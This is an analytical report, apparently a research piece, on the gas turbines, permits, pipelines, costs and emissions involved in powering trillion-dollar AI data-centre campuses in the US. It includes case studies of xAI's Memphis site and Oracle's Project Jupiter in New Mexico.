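To use a generator's power, a campus also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is increasingly a tighter constraint than the generators. A campus that generates its own electricity needs many of the same products for both its power plant and its data halls. Power from a large plant usually passes through one set of transformers as it leaves the plant and another at the data halls, so a campus drawing 24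 GW could need around 50 GW of transformer capacity.

GE Vernova's electrical division had $41 billion of equipment on order in July, nearly three times the revenue it expects this year. Data centres ordered more than $5 billion of its products in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025. The company made about 9,000 units of one common type of switchgear last year and plans about 10,500 this year. Its factories around the world are filling $800 million of US transformer orders.

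Manufacturers can expand this production more easily than turbine production, and several are doing so. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova is adding capacity for high-voltage switchgear and circuit breakers in Pennsylvania (American Machinist, *GE Expanding Power Transmission Plant*, 2026). It is also spending $34.5 million on a transformer factory in Louisiana (Lutz, *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity*, 2026). The Louisiana investment is tiny compared with the division's order book, so it will do little by itself to fill those orders.

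Skilled workers may be harder to add. SemiAnalysis estimates that data-centre construction will have 288,000 too few workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on a site, and their share could approach 40% by 2030.

The power plant takes fewer workers to build than the data halls. A large combined-cycle plant employs about half a construction worker per megawatt at its peak. Guernsey, a 1,875 MW plant in Ohio, had close to 1,000 workers, and Homer City has a similar ratio, with more than 2,000 for 4.5 GW. On a gigawatt campus, according to Holbrook and colleagues, the plant accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce, which implies 2,000 to 2,500 workers for the whole campus. A company that built all 20 GW of a trillion-dollar campus at once would need 40,000 to 50,000 workers in one place. Building it in stages over five years would require far fewer at any one time,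 but would leave little room for delay before 2031.

The few boilermakers available to build combined-cycle plants also maintain existing plants and refineries, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall. Assembling electrical rooms and pipework in a factory can ease the wider labour shortage. SemiAnalysis estimates that this cuts on-site labour by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%.

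Engines also need skilled mechanics after they start running. Caterpillar recommends a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours, or about every two and a half years for an engine that rarely stops. A trillion-dollar campus with 7,700 engines would need about 60 of these overhauls a week, on top of routine servicing.

### An estimate for 2031 and 2036

Manufacturers' plans can roughly indicate how much gas capacity US data centres could have by each date. The estimate below starts with worldwide turbine output, including aeroderivatives. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make perhaps 52 GW a year now. This assumes 10 GW for Mitsubishi, a guess based on Pandey and colleagues' comparison with its rivals' low years. If all three meet their targets and newcomers add 5 GW, output reaches about 78 GW in 2030. The estimate holds output at that level afterwards.

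Large plants take about two years to build once the turbines arrive, so only turbines delivered by the end of 2029 are likely to be running by the end of 2031. Manufacturers would deliver about 190 GW of turbines from 2027 through 2029. For plants running by the end of 2036, the delivery cutoff is the end of 2034, and manufacturers would deliver 580 GW from 2027 through then.

The middle case assumes that American buyers get 40% of these turbines, because the United States has a third of the world's gas capacity in development and its data-centre companies can outbid most other customers. Half of the American share goes to data centres, matching their share of Global Energy Monitor's count, so data centres in the United States get 20% of world output. GE Vernova reports the same percentage for data centres in all countries. Makers' gas-turbine ratings probably exclude the steam turbines that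 a combined-cycle plant adds, so the estimate also assumes that half the gas turbines go into such plants and that steam raises those plants' output by 50%.

Engines, fuel cells and small turbines from other makers add further capacity. INNIO's plans imply about 32 GW from 2027 to 2030. If all other engine makers together match INNIO, and fuel cells and small turbines add 18 GW, the total is 82 GW by 2030 and 212 GW by 2035. These machines take about a year to install, and in the middle case half of them go to US data centres. All cases include 10 GW for plants already running or with their machines on site.

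| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of world turbines going to US data centres | 11% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of engines, fuel cells and small turbines | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| **Capacity by end of 2031 (GW)** | **57** | **99** | **138** |
| of which large and aeroderivative turbines | 26 | 48 | 71 |
| of which engines, fuel cells and small turbines | 21 | 41 | 57 |
| **Capacity by end of 2036 (GW)** | **144** | **261** | **376** |
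| of which large and aeroderivative turbines | 81 | 145 | 218 |
| of which engines, fuel cells and small turbines | 53 | 106 | 148 |

The middle figure for 2031 is about a third higher than the 75 GW already on order, which seems reasonable with four years of engine sales still to come. Reaching it would require about 18 GW of data-centre plants to open each year. The US will add about that much gas capacity for all purposes combined if the 52 GW now under construction opens over three years. The middle case would therefore be hard to reach, and the low case is closer to the current pace of construction.

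At present costs, a trillion-dollar campus would have 20 GW of computers, so three would need roughly 80 to 100 GW of generators, including spares. By 2031 they would take nearly all the capacity in the middle case, leaving almost nothing for other US data centres, and in the low case there wouldn't be enough. By 2036 they would need less than 40% of the middle-case capacity. The supply of generators would then no longer rule out three such campuses, but their owners would still have to compete for a large share of it.

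Three campuses of 100 GW each would need 330 to 350 GW of generators. That is more than three times the middle estimate of the gas capacity available to US data centres in 2031, and well above the middle estimate for 2036. Only the high estimate for 2036 is large enough, and the three campuses would need about nine-tenths of it. One 100 GW campus, with 110 to 117 GW of generators, would be possible by 2036 in the middle case.

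The 2031 estimate depends most on timing. If all deliveries and construction ran a year late, the middle estimate would fall from 99 GW to 68 GW, too little for three campuses even at present costs. The same delay would cut the 2036 estimate by only about an eighth. That estimate depends more on the share of world turbine output that goes to US data centres. Every extra five percentage points would add about 36 GW. If turbine makers did not expand, the 2036 estimate would fall by about 41 GW.

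The estimate leaves out power that campuses could buy from the grid. About 80% of GE Vernova's contracts are with traditional customers such as utilities, and some of those plants will also serve data centres. A grid connection also reduces the need for spares, and Holbrook and colleagues see a clear trend towards designing data centres with less backup. With no spares, three campuses at present costs would need 72 GW.

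Manufacturers could also build more turbines than they now plan, since a buyer with $1 trillion to spend could pay for new factories too. GE Vernova already funds its expansion from customers' down payments. If the company returned to its 2001 output of 60 GW a year from 2031 and sold all the additional turbines to US data centres for combined-cycle plants, the 2036 total would rise to more than 400 GW, enough for three 100 GW campuses. The casting firms would have to expand first, and they would need contracts long enough to protect them from another slump. Buyers would probably have to sign those contracts by about 2028 to get the turbines on time.

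## Case reports: what has happened at gas-powered campuses

A company that has ordered generators can still wait a long time for power. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in southern New Mexico had finished buildings but no electricity in early November 2026 (Gentin, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026). The state had not approved the power plant, and the gas pipeline was late. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running a data centre in Memphis on rented generators within months. The table compares these two projects with a Texas campus that has no grid connection and a Louisiana campus that will buy its power from a utility.

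| Campus | Power supply | Early step | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis and Southaven | 41 turbines, 1.2 GW | Bought the Southaven site in July 2025 | Permanent plant approved March 2026 |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Shackelford County, Texas | Over 500 engines, 2.3 GW | Ordered the plant in October 2025 | About to start in September 2026 |
| Oracle's Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Fuel cells, up to 2.45 GW | Applied for air permits in November 2025 | No permit in early November 2026 |
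| Meta's Hyperion, Louisiana | A utility's combined-cycle plants | Pipeline application in July 2026 | Pipeline due February 2028 |

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024. It installed 100,000 AI chips in four months, according to Pandey and colleagues, and did not wait for the grid. The company rented 16 MW turbines, small enough to travel on ordinary trucks, from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. It also used 34 truck-mounted engine units from VoltaGrid, which sells power from generators it owns. By the end of 2025, xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres. Colossus 1 has since moved to grid power, which lets its generators serve as backup.

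xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre, across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The data centre is a few hundred metres north of the border, and an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in Southaven for the plant in July 2025. This made Mississippi responsible for the permit, whereas Shelby County, Tennessee, had handled the one for the Colossus 1 turbines. Holbrook and colleagues report that Mississippi classed the Southaven turbines as "temporary", so xAI could run them for up to a year before it needed an air permit. In March 2026 the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

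Opponents challenged the temporary exemption in federal court, and the case was still open in September 2026. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months, but Holbrook and colleagues say this works only for piston engines, because any turbine that burns 10 million Btu an hour or more falls under a federal emission standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in January 2026. A 16 MW simple-cycle turbine burns about 160 million Btu an hour. Mississippi relied on a state rule instead.

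xAI already has a permit for the permanent plant, so the ruling may matter more to the next developer who wants to start with rented turbines. Developers who start with rented engines would still have the federal exemption, but only for a year.

xAI also had an advantage in financing. It probably paid for the plant with shareholders' money, so it did not have to satisfy a lender first. Most developers do, and they can easily get stuck. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable tenant, and tenants want a believable start date, but the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on the equipment.

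### Air-permit thresholds

As described earlier, air regulators count what a plant would emit at full output all year. For nitrogen oxides the calculation is:

tons per year = capacity × 8,760 hours × emissions per kilowatt-hour

At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plant of about 259 MW would reach the 250-ton threshold at which engines and simple-cycle turbines need the full federal review, called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. The threshold for combined-cycle plants is 100 tons because the EPA classes them as steam-electric plants. Any plant that could emit 100 tons also needs a separate operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act. This permit gathers all of the plant's obligations into one document but sets no new limits.

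The full review requires the owner to use the best available pollution controls, model the plant's effect on local air and usually supply a year of air measurements. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. The regulator must decide within a year of receiving a complete application, although Holbrook and colleagues found no national data on how long decisions take.

Smaller plants get a lighter state review. A large plant qualifies too if its developer accepts a legally binding cap on its fuel or running hours. Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source. If the owner later wants to change the cap, the plant has to go through the full review as if it were new.

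A trillion-dollar campus could not realistically avoid the full review. At present costs, it would draw 24 GW. Generating that much power at 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would release about 23,000 tons a year, more than 90 times the 250-ton threshold. The developer would have to split the generators among 93 separate plants to keep each below the threshold, but regulators can count neighbouring plants as one source. The cleanest combined-cycle plants emit roughly a fifth as much per kilowatt-hour, but they would still release almost 5,000 tons a year, and their threshold is 100 tons. Even fuel cells emitting at the rate Oracle expects in New Mexico would reach 250 tons at about 17 GW.

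The review might take two years, including the air measurements. A campus planned for 2036 could allow for that, but one planned for 2031 would have to apply very soon. The modelling may be a bigger obstacle, because the owner has to show that the plant would not push the area's air pollution over federal limits. Spreading the generators across several counties would make that easier to show.

Areas that fail the federal ozone standard have stricter rules, such as the 25-ton threshold in Dallas and Houston. The owner of a new plant in these areas must also pay to cut emissions from other local sources by 1.1 to 1.5 tons for each ton the plant adds. A trillion-dollar campus emitting 23,000 tons would need 25,000 to 35,000 tons of cuts, which would be very hard to find near one city.

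### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, is meant to hold 1.3 GW of computers for OpenAI. In November 2025 its developers tried to use emission caps to get permits for more than 3 GW of generation. They applied separately for two power plants, East and West, and proposed to cap each plant's emissions at just under 250 tons a year. The West plant would have had 54 turbines with a combined capacity of 1,677 MW. Without a cap, the East plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developers asked for a limit of 248.9 tons.

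New Mexico's Environment Department decided it could not enforce caps so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department then announced that it intended to issue the permits. But it received more than 7,000 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. It also moved its decision deadline from 22 April to 21 July, as Prokop reported in *New Mexico delays decision on data center air permits* (2026).

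The developers withdrew both applications on 27 April. The same day, Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells would replace the planned turbines and diesel generators. Holbrook and colleagues put the new plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at about 37 tons a year, 92% less than under the turbine plan.

Opposition continued after the switch to fuel cells, which still turn gas into carbon dioxide. Lawmakers and community groups objected to the campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year (D'Ammassa, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, 2026). The state first scheduled the new hearing for 19 October, then moved it up to 14 September, and environmental lawyers complained that this was too rushed (Bowling, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*, 2026).

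The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceedings in late August, so that hearing did not take place as planned. The court also suspended an emergency authorisation to use water from a new well for construction, according to Willis (2026) in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*. On 1 September it refused to let the permit case partly resume, according to Bowling (2026) in *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*. On 17 September the justices unanimously lifted the stay and rejected an environmental group's challenge, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

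The court had delayed the project by less than a month, but more problems followed in October. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that new modelling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations. Oracle responded by promising to cut emissions by more than 30%, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). Construction of the power plant had still not begun in mid-October, according to Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

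The department's deadline for a decision was 23 November. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic and reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on it. By 5 November the state and the developers had asked to postpone the hearing, which made a decision by 23 November very unlikely. Gentin notes that the developers had never sought a delay before.

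A year after the first applications, Project Jupiter still had no air permit. Pennsylvania approved an air permit for the Homer City plant, which is almost twice as large, within seven months of the plant's announcement. The difference suggests that a developer's choice of state can matter more than how clean its generators are. But clean generators can face legal challenges in other states too. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for a 72.9 MW fuel-cell plant at an Amazon data centre.

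### Running a campus without a grid

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will be a large test of off-grid power. Pandey and colleagues report that OpenAI and Oracle ordered its 2.3 GW plant in October 2025, the largest order ever for on-site gas generation. In September 2026, about 11 months after the order, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating imminently. New customers were waiting 15 to 24 months for engines, so the supplier had probably reserved some before OpenAI and Oracle signed. The campus could start without all 1.4 GW of its computers running, since companies usually open large campuses one building at a time.

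Using over 500 small engines makes breakdowns easier to handle, because losing one removes only about 0.2% of the plant's capacity. Sudden changes in the computers' demand are more dangerous. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the load rises and falls very quickly.

At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these can twist the long shaft of a turbine and its generator back and forth, which wears it out early. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

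Larger swings can upset the frequency of the whole campus. The engines all turn in step, at a speed that keeps the current alternating 60 times a second (60 Hz). If part of the load disappears, the engines go on producing the same power for a moment, and the surplus makes them speed up. The initial rate is:

change in Hz per second = 60 × change in load ÷ (2 × *H* × running capacity)

*H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Suppose that a campus has 2 GW of generators running, *H* is 2 seconds and a training run crashes, cutting the load by 400 MW. The frequency would start to rise at 3 Hz per second. Unless something absorbed the surplus, safety equipment would soon start disconnecting generators. On a grid with 80 GW of similar generators running, the same crash would raise the frequency by less than 0.1 Hz per second.

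Batteries can respond within a fraction of a second, which gives the engines time to adjust. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds such plants, said in July 2026 that its data-centre clients' batteries average half the power capacity of their gas generators. At that ratio, an off-grid trillion-dollar campus with 33 GW of generators would need about 16 GW of batteries, over 100 times as much as xAI installed at Colossus 1. An operator can reduce the battery capacity needed by programming the chips to change their power use more gradually, but this may slow training.

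Batteries are less useful in a short circuit because, like fuel cells, they may supply too little current to trip a circuit breaker. The engines in Shackelford County can supply enough. A campus without turbines or engines can add synchronous condensers, which are large motors that spin without driving anything. They provide fault current and inertia, but the campus has to buy and maintain them.

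Oracle's switch to fuel cells in New Mexico made its air permit easier to obtain but complicated its electrical design, because fuel cells take time to respond to sudden rises in load. Bloom covers the gap by pairing its fuel cells with supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate from industry contacts that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW in the existing precedent.

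It isn't yet clear how reliable these campuses will be. The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time on average. Some off-grid projects plan for 99% (88 hours without power a year) or 99.9% (9 hours), and expect to do better once they connect to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues say they increasingly hear about reliability problems in the industry, but they give no failure rates.

### Pipeline branches to the campuses

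Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will avoid most of these electrical problems because it will draw power from the grid. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, is adding combined-cycle plants to serve the campus, and they need a new gas line. A subsidiary of Energy Transfer plans to build this line, the 13.2-mile lateral mentioned earlier, from 36-inch pipe with a capacity of 1 Bcf/d. Although the line is short and needs no compressors, the company expects to deliver gas in February 2028, 19 months after it filed the federal application in July 2026.

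A line of that size could fuel almost 7 GW of combined-cycle plants, far more than any of the off-grid campuses now needs. A 24 GW campus with the same type of plant would need nearly four such lines. Crews could build them at the same time, so four lines would not have to take four times as long as one, but the campus would also need larger pipelines upstream.

Project Jupiter's pipeline is longer and has met much more resistance. According to the Federal Register (2026), the pipeline company Transwestern applied on 29 January to build the Green Chile line, about 17.8 miles of 24-inch pipe. It applied under a blanket certificate, which lets a company build a routine project without a full FERC order unless someone protests. The line was due on 15 August 2026, but it had no approved route on that date.

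Transwestern's new date is 1 February 2027. To meet it, the company needed a FERC order by about November. Holbrook and colleagues found no comparable project that FERC had approved so quickly. They expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough gas for the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus will have the computing power of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. Both estimates predate the latest delay to the air permit.

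State officials have objected to the pipeline as well as the power plant. Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused in March to let the pipeline cross state trust land, and in July she rejected Energy Transfer's request to reconsider (Schulz, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*, 2026). She cited environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would receive (D'Ammassa, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, 2026). In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review of the project "inadequate" (Bowling, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*, 2026).

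The commissioner's refusal may not be final. A company with a FERC certificate can go to court to take the land it needs, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this includes land owned by a state. But using that power would take time and probably lead to another lawsuit.

Texas developers can often avoid FERC oversight by building their own gas pipelines inside the state. The developer Crusoe filed its own plans for a 16-inch line to a power plant at its Abilene campus. Another developer, Trailblazer Infrastructure, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, which is very little compared with the cost of a campus. But a company building a purely private line can't force landowners to sell, so one refusal can make it change the route.

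Some companies also truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready. This works for a small first phase, but a truck carries only about half a million cubic feet, so a gigawatt of engines would need around 400 truckloads a day.

Gas contracts can show how much of a proposed campus is firmly planned. Nexus Hubbard's developers have applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but their contract with Energy Transfer is for 0.15 Bcf/d, enough for about 750 MW of the engines they have ordered. Running all the generators would take about seven times as much gas. The developers may sign more contracts later, or they may have asked for a large permit so they can decide later how much to build.

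In mid-October 2026, Congress was still considering the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which might speed up some of these approvals. Heatmap News asked at the time whether the bill would help Project Jupiter. A faster federal review could help with the Green Chile pipeline, but the state would still handle the air permit, so a law that changed only federal procedures would not remove the project's other main delay.

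FERC's proposal to widen its blanket certificates (Howland, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*, 2026) might help less, because Green Chile started with a blanket certificate and still needed an order from FERC. The proposal would be more useful for pipelines that nobody opposes.

### From 3 GW to a trillion-dollar campus

Holbrook and colleagues expected behind-the-meter plants to power about 3 GW of computers in the United States by the end of 2026. At present costs, one trillion-dollar campus would have about 20 GW of computers, and three would have about 60 GW. They also expect the total powered by behind-the-meter plants to at least double each year for several years. If it exactly doubled every year, it would pass 20 GW in 2029 and 60 GW in spring 2031.

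Those totals would be spread over dozens of sites, and individual campuses are growing more slowly. Shackelford County's 1.4 GW of computers would have to grow 14-fold to reach the size of a trillion-dollar campus. Many of the next projects are no larger. Google plans 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. In Wyoming, it plans 900 MW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of large turbines. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generators.

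xAI has proved that a rich company can start a large data centre on gas within months. Its speed says less about how long an average project would take, because it relied on rented turbines and a temporary exemption. Solaris and VoltaGrid have only so many machines to rent, and the federal court may rule against the exemption. The companies that moved first could also choose the sites with the easiest permits and the nearest pipelines. Later projects will have more experienced builders and suppliers, which should make up for some of this.

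The delays in New Mexico don't represent the average project either. Reporters cover a campus whose case reaches the state Supreme Court much more closely than one that gets its permit without a dispute. So few gigawatt-scale gas campuses are operating that nobody can yet calculate a reliable failure rate or a typical construction time.

A company would probably build a 20 GW campus in stages, each of which could be about the size of the Shackelford County campus. That would take 14 stages, or about five years at three a year. The company would not have to build anything much larger than existing projects at any one time. But the stages would share air, roads and a workforce, and regulators could treat all the generators as one source of pollution under a single permit. A lawsuit over that permit could then stop every stage that had not yet started.

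## Estimates of cost, price effects and emissions

Gas plants now cost about twice as much as they did in 2023. That is unlikely to stop a company with $1 trillion to spend, because the power plant is a small part of a campus's cost and the gas is usually an even smaller part. Higher gas prices would do more harm to other gas users.

### The price of a gas plant

Aschenbrenner's figure of $100 billion for 100 GW of gas plants equals $1,000 per kilowatt. BloombergNEF found that the average US combined-cycle project cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, 66% more than in 2023 (Saul, 2026, *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says*). More recently, IEEFA, a think tank that argues against most new gas plants, put the newest proposals at $2,500 or more, roughly triple the cost of plants built in the early 2020s. In March 2026 an energy investor at the private-equity firm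 Carlyle said the cost had passed $3,000 (Kearney, 2026, *Cost to build gas plants has tripled over the last decade*).

These figures differ partly because developers who ordered turbines early paid less for them. Latitude Media describes research by GridLab and others in which plants due within a few years cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, while those due in 2030 or 2031 routinely cost $2,000 or more. Homer City's $10 billion budget comes to about $2,200 per kilowatt. The $33.3 billion for the Portsmouth plants comes to about $3,600 per kilowatt, although the total may cover more than the plants.

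According to Martos, Global Energy Monitor estimates that all 378 GW of planned US gas capacity would cost more than $647 billion, or about $1,700 per kilowatt. At IEEFA's figure of $2,500 per kilowatt, the total would be $945 billion.

SemiAnalysis estimates that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Each gigawatt of computers needs 1.3 to 1.6 GW of generators, so the plant costs roughly $3,000 to $3,800 per kilowatt of generating capacity. The plant for a 20 GW campus would cost $100 billion, a tenth of a $1 trillion budget. If plant costs doubled, the same budget would buy about 10% fewer computers.

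### The fuel bill

A 1 GW load running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Generating that much electricity at 6,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour takes about 56 trillion Btu of gas, which costs $170 million at $3 per million Btu and $560 million at $10.

The table compares fuel with the other main costs of a campus with 20 GW of computers and a total draw of 24 GW. It uses Epoch AI's construction and equipment costs, with an assumed life of five years for servers and 20 years for everything else. It leaves out interest, wages and maintenance.

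| Yearly cost of a 20 GW campus | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Servers and networking | 104 |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 12 |
| Off-grid power plant | 5 |
| Gas at $3 per million Btu | 4 |
| Gas at $10 | 13 |
| Gas at $28.51, the European price in October 2026 | 38 |

Gas would have to reach about $90 per million Btu to cost as much as everything else in the table combined. With gas at $3 per million Btu, simple-cycle turbines would raise the fuel bill by more than half, to about $6 billion, or 6% of the yearly cost of the servers and networking.

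Fuel looks even cheaper when compared with estimates of revenue. Holbrook and colleagues say that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%, so a company could recover the cost of a power plant in 20 days. This figure is better read as what the best-used computers can earn than as an average, because at that rate a 20 GW campus would earn $2 trillion a year, about 6% of US GDP, and much of a laboratory's computing goes to training and research, which earn no revenue directly.

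The argument also holds at a lower figure. A campus must earn at least $6 billion a year per gigawatt of computers to cover the costs in the first three rows of the table, and gas at $10 would add only 11% to that.

### Who would pay for scarcity

Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, told Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that the largest data-centre companies care whether they can get power but hardly care about its price. He thought Anthropic could pay 100 times as much for electricity and recover the cost by adding about $10 to a $100 subscription. This is a rough illustration, but the table supports his general point.

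Few other gas users could pay nearly as much as data centres. A utility's combined-cycle plant burning $10 gas would spend $64 on fuel per megawatt-hour, more than the $47.39 that EIA expected electricity to sell for in northern Texas in 2027. A fertiliser factory uses gas as a raw material and competes with factories abroad, so it might have to cut production. Households can turn down their heating only by a limited amount.

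If the gas price rose by $1 per million Btu for all US users, they would pay about $35 billion more a year in total. A rise from EIA's 2027 forecast of $2.88 to the $5 that large producers want would cost them about $74 billion a year. Some of that money would go to the owners of wells that were already profitable.

LNG exporters could pass much of the increase on to foreign buyers. Their contracts typically set the price at 115% of Henry Hub plus a liquefaction fee, according to Stockman, so a rise from $3 to $5 would cost the buyer an extra $2.30. More than half of the world's contracted LNG will have prices tied to Henry Hub by 2033. A shortage caused by American data centres could therefore raise heating and electricity bills in Europe and Asia.

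Long contracts would reduce the harm to other gas users. If an AI company paid producers to drill new wells before its campus opened, it would add supply as well as demand. Competition for gas would be worst during a cold spell, when wells freeze and producers can't drill replacements in time. Prices would then have to rise until some users stopped burning gas, and an AI company would be among the last to stop unless its contract or a regulator required it to stop sooner.

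### Modelled effects on gas and electricity prices

Using Rystad's data, Stockman forecasts that the wholesale gas price will average 80% more between 2026 and 2040 than in the past decade, or about $5.70 per million Btu. LNG exports account for most of the rise. Data centres add about 17% to power plants' gas demand by the mid-2030s, but Stockman does not calculate their separate effect on the price.

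The most detailed study of electricity prices is *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, by Kay, Kilian and Taylor of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They modelled 22 grid regions using data on every existing and planned US power plant and data centre. For each hour from 2026 to 2030, they calculated the cheapest set of generators that could meet demand with and without the new data centres. The rise in the wholesale price is the difference between the two cases in the cost of the most expensive generator needed.

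The results depend mainly on how many data centres connect. In the middle scenarios, 60% of the proposed capacity connects, and in the low scenario, 30% does. Monthly wholesale prices rise by at most 12% in the mildest case and by over 40% in some months in the most severe. The economists assume that wholesale power makes up half of the retail price, and estimate that data centres would add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual consumer inflation by about 2030. Electricity is 1.27% of consumer spending, so the upper figure corresponds to a roughly 10% rise in electricity prices. If developers built only a quarter of the planned solar capacity and no new onshore wind, inflation would rise by up to another 0.10 percentage points.

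The study offers little evidence on off-grid campuses, because it excludes them from grid demand and takes its gas prices from EIA's forecasts. An off-grid campus doesn't use local power lines, but it buys gas in the same market as utilities. Since gas generates about 40% of US electricity, a higher gas price would also raise the electricity bills of people who live far from any data centre.

Local price effects can be much larger. Early in 2026, EIA modelled what would happen if electricity demand grew 50% faster than the agency expected. In that scenario, wholesale prices in 2027 rose by 4–5% in most regions but by 79% in northern Texas, which has few links to other grids, according to Utility Dive. However, FactSet (2026) found that actual Texas prices stayed fairly stable during a heat wave, despite record demand and OpenAI's Abilene campus drawing about 400 MW more than before.

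US retail electricity prices rose 2.5% after inflation in 2025, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study described in E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. In earlier years they had generally kept pace with inflation. Data centres are only one possible cause, because turbines and grid equipment have also become more expensive. New customers used to lower everyone's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs.

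In March 2026 seven technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, were due to sign a White House pledge to supply their own new generation and pay for the grid upgrades their data centres need, according to Argus Media's *Big Tech to sign pledge to pay for AI buildout* (2026). The pledge would protect households from the cost of new power lines but not from higher gas prices, which companies could cause by building gas plants to meet it.

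### Carbon dioxide and methane

Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A gigawatt of combined-cycle plants running all year would emit about 3 million tonnes, and a gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines about 4.6 million. At present costs, a trillion-dollar campus running at full power would emit 71 million tonnes a year with combined-cycle plants or 112 million with simple-cycle turbines. A 100 GW campus with combined-cycle plants would emit about 300 million tonnes a year, equal to about 6% of US carbon dioxide emissions.

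Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, calculated emissions for 99 proposed gas plants at data centres, with a combined capacity of 126 GW. If developers built them all and ran them at 60% of capacity, the plants would emit 318 million tonnes a year, compared with 1,485 million from the whole US power industry in 2025. Running constantly, they would add about a third to the industry's emissions. The calculation assumes simple-cycle equipment, and many of the plants will never open.

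Some gas also leaks before it is burned. Methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and more than 80 times as much over 20 years. Estimates of average US leakage mostly fall between 1% and 3% of production, with official inventories near the bottom of the range and aerial surveys often higher. The table adds leakage to the emissions of a 100 GW campus powered by combined-cycle plants.

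| Gas leaked | Total over 100 years (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year) | Total over 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 297 | 297 |
| 1% | 328 | 383 |
| 2% | 359 | 468 |
| 3% | 390 | 554 |

If 3% of the gas leaked, methane would nearly double the campus's warming effect over 20 years. Leakage varies widely between fields and tends to be higher in the Permian, where gas is a by-product of oil production, than in Appalachia. Piston engines add to methane emissions because some of the gas passes through them unburned.

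A West Texas campus would not cause all of this leakage, since oil producers would bring up much of the gas anyway. But it would cause the leaks from any new wells that its demand made worth drilling.

### Federal climate rules

Federal climate rules no longer hinder new gas plants. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). On 14 September it repealed the carbon-capture standard for new gas turbines that run most of the time, which would have been a serious obstacle to powering data centres with gas (EPA, 2026). The agency also proposed to repeal its remaining greenhouse-gas standards for power plants.

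The EPA argues that even eliminating all carbon dioxide from US power plants would have no meaningful effect on the global climate. When the agency first proposed the repeal in 2025, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council compared this argument to sending no fire engines because no single one could put out the fire, according to Heatmap's *The One Word Trump Is Using to Erase Greenhouse Gas Rules*. If US power plants were a country, they would be the world's sixth-largest emitter. A 100 GW campus would emit less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide, but few single sites of any kind would emit more.

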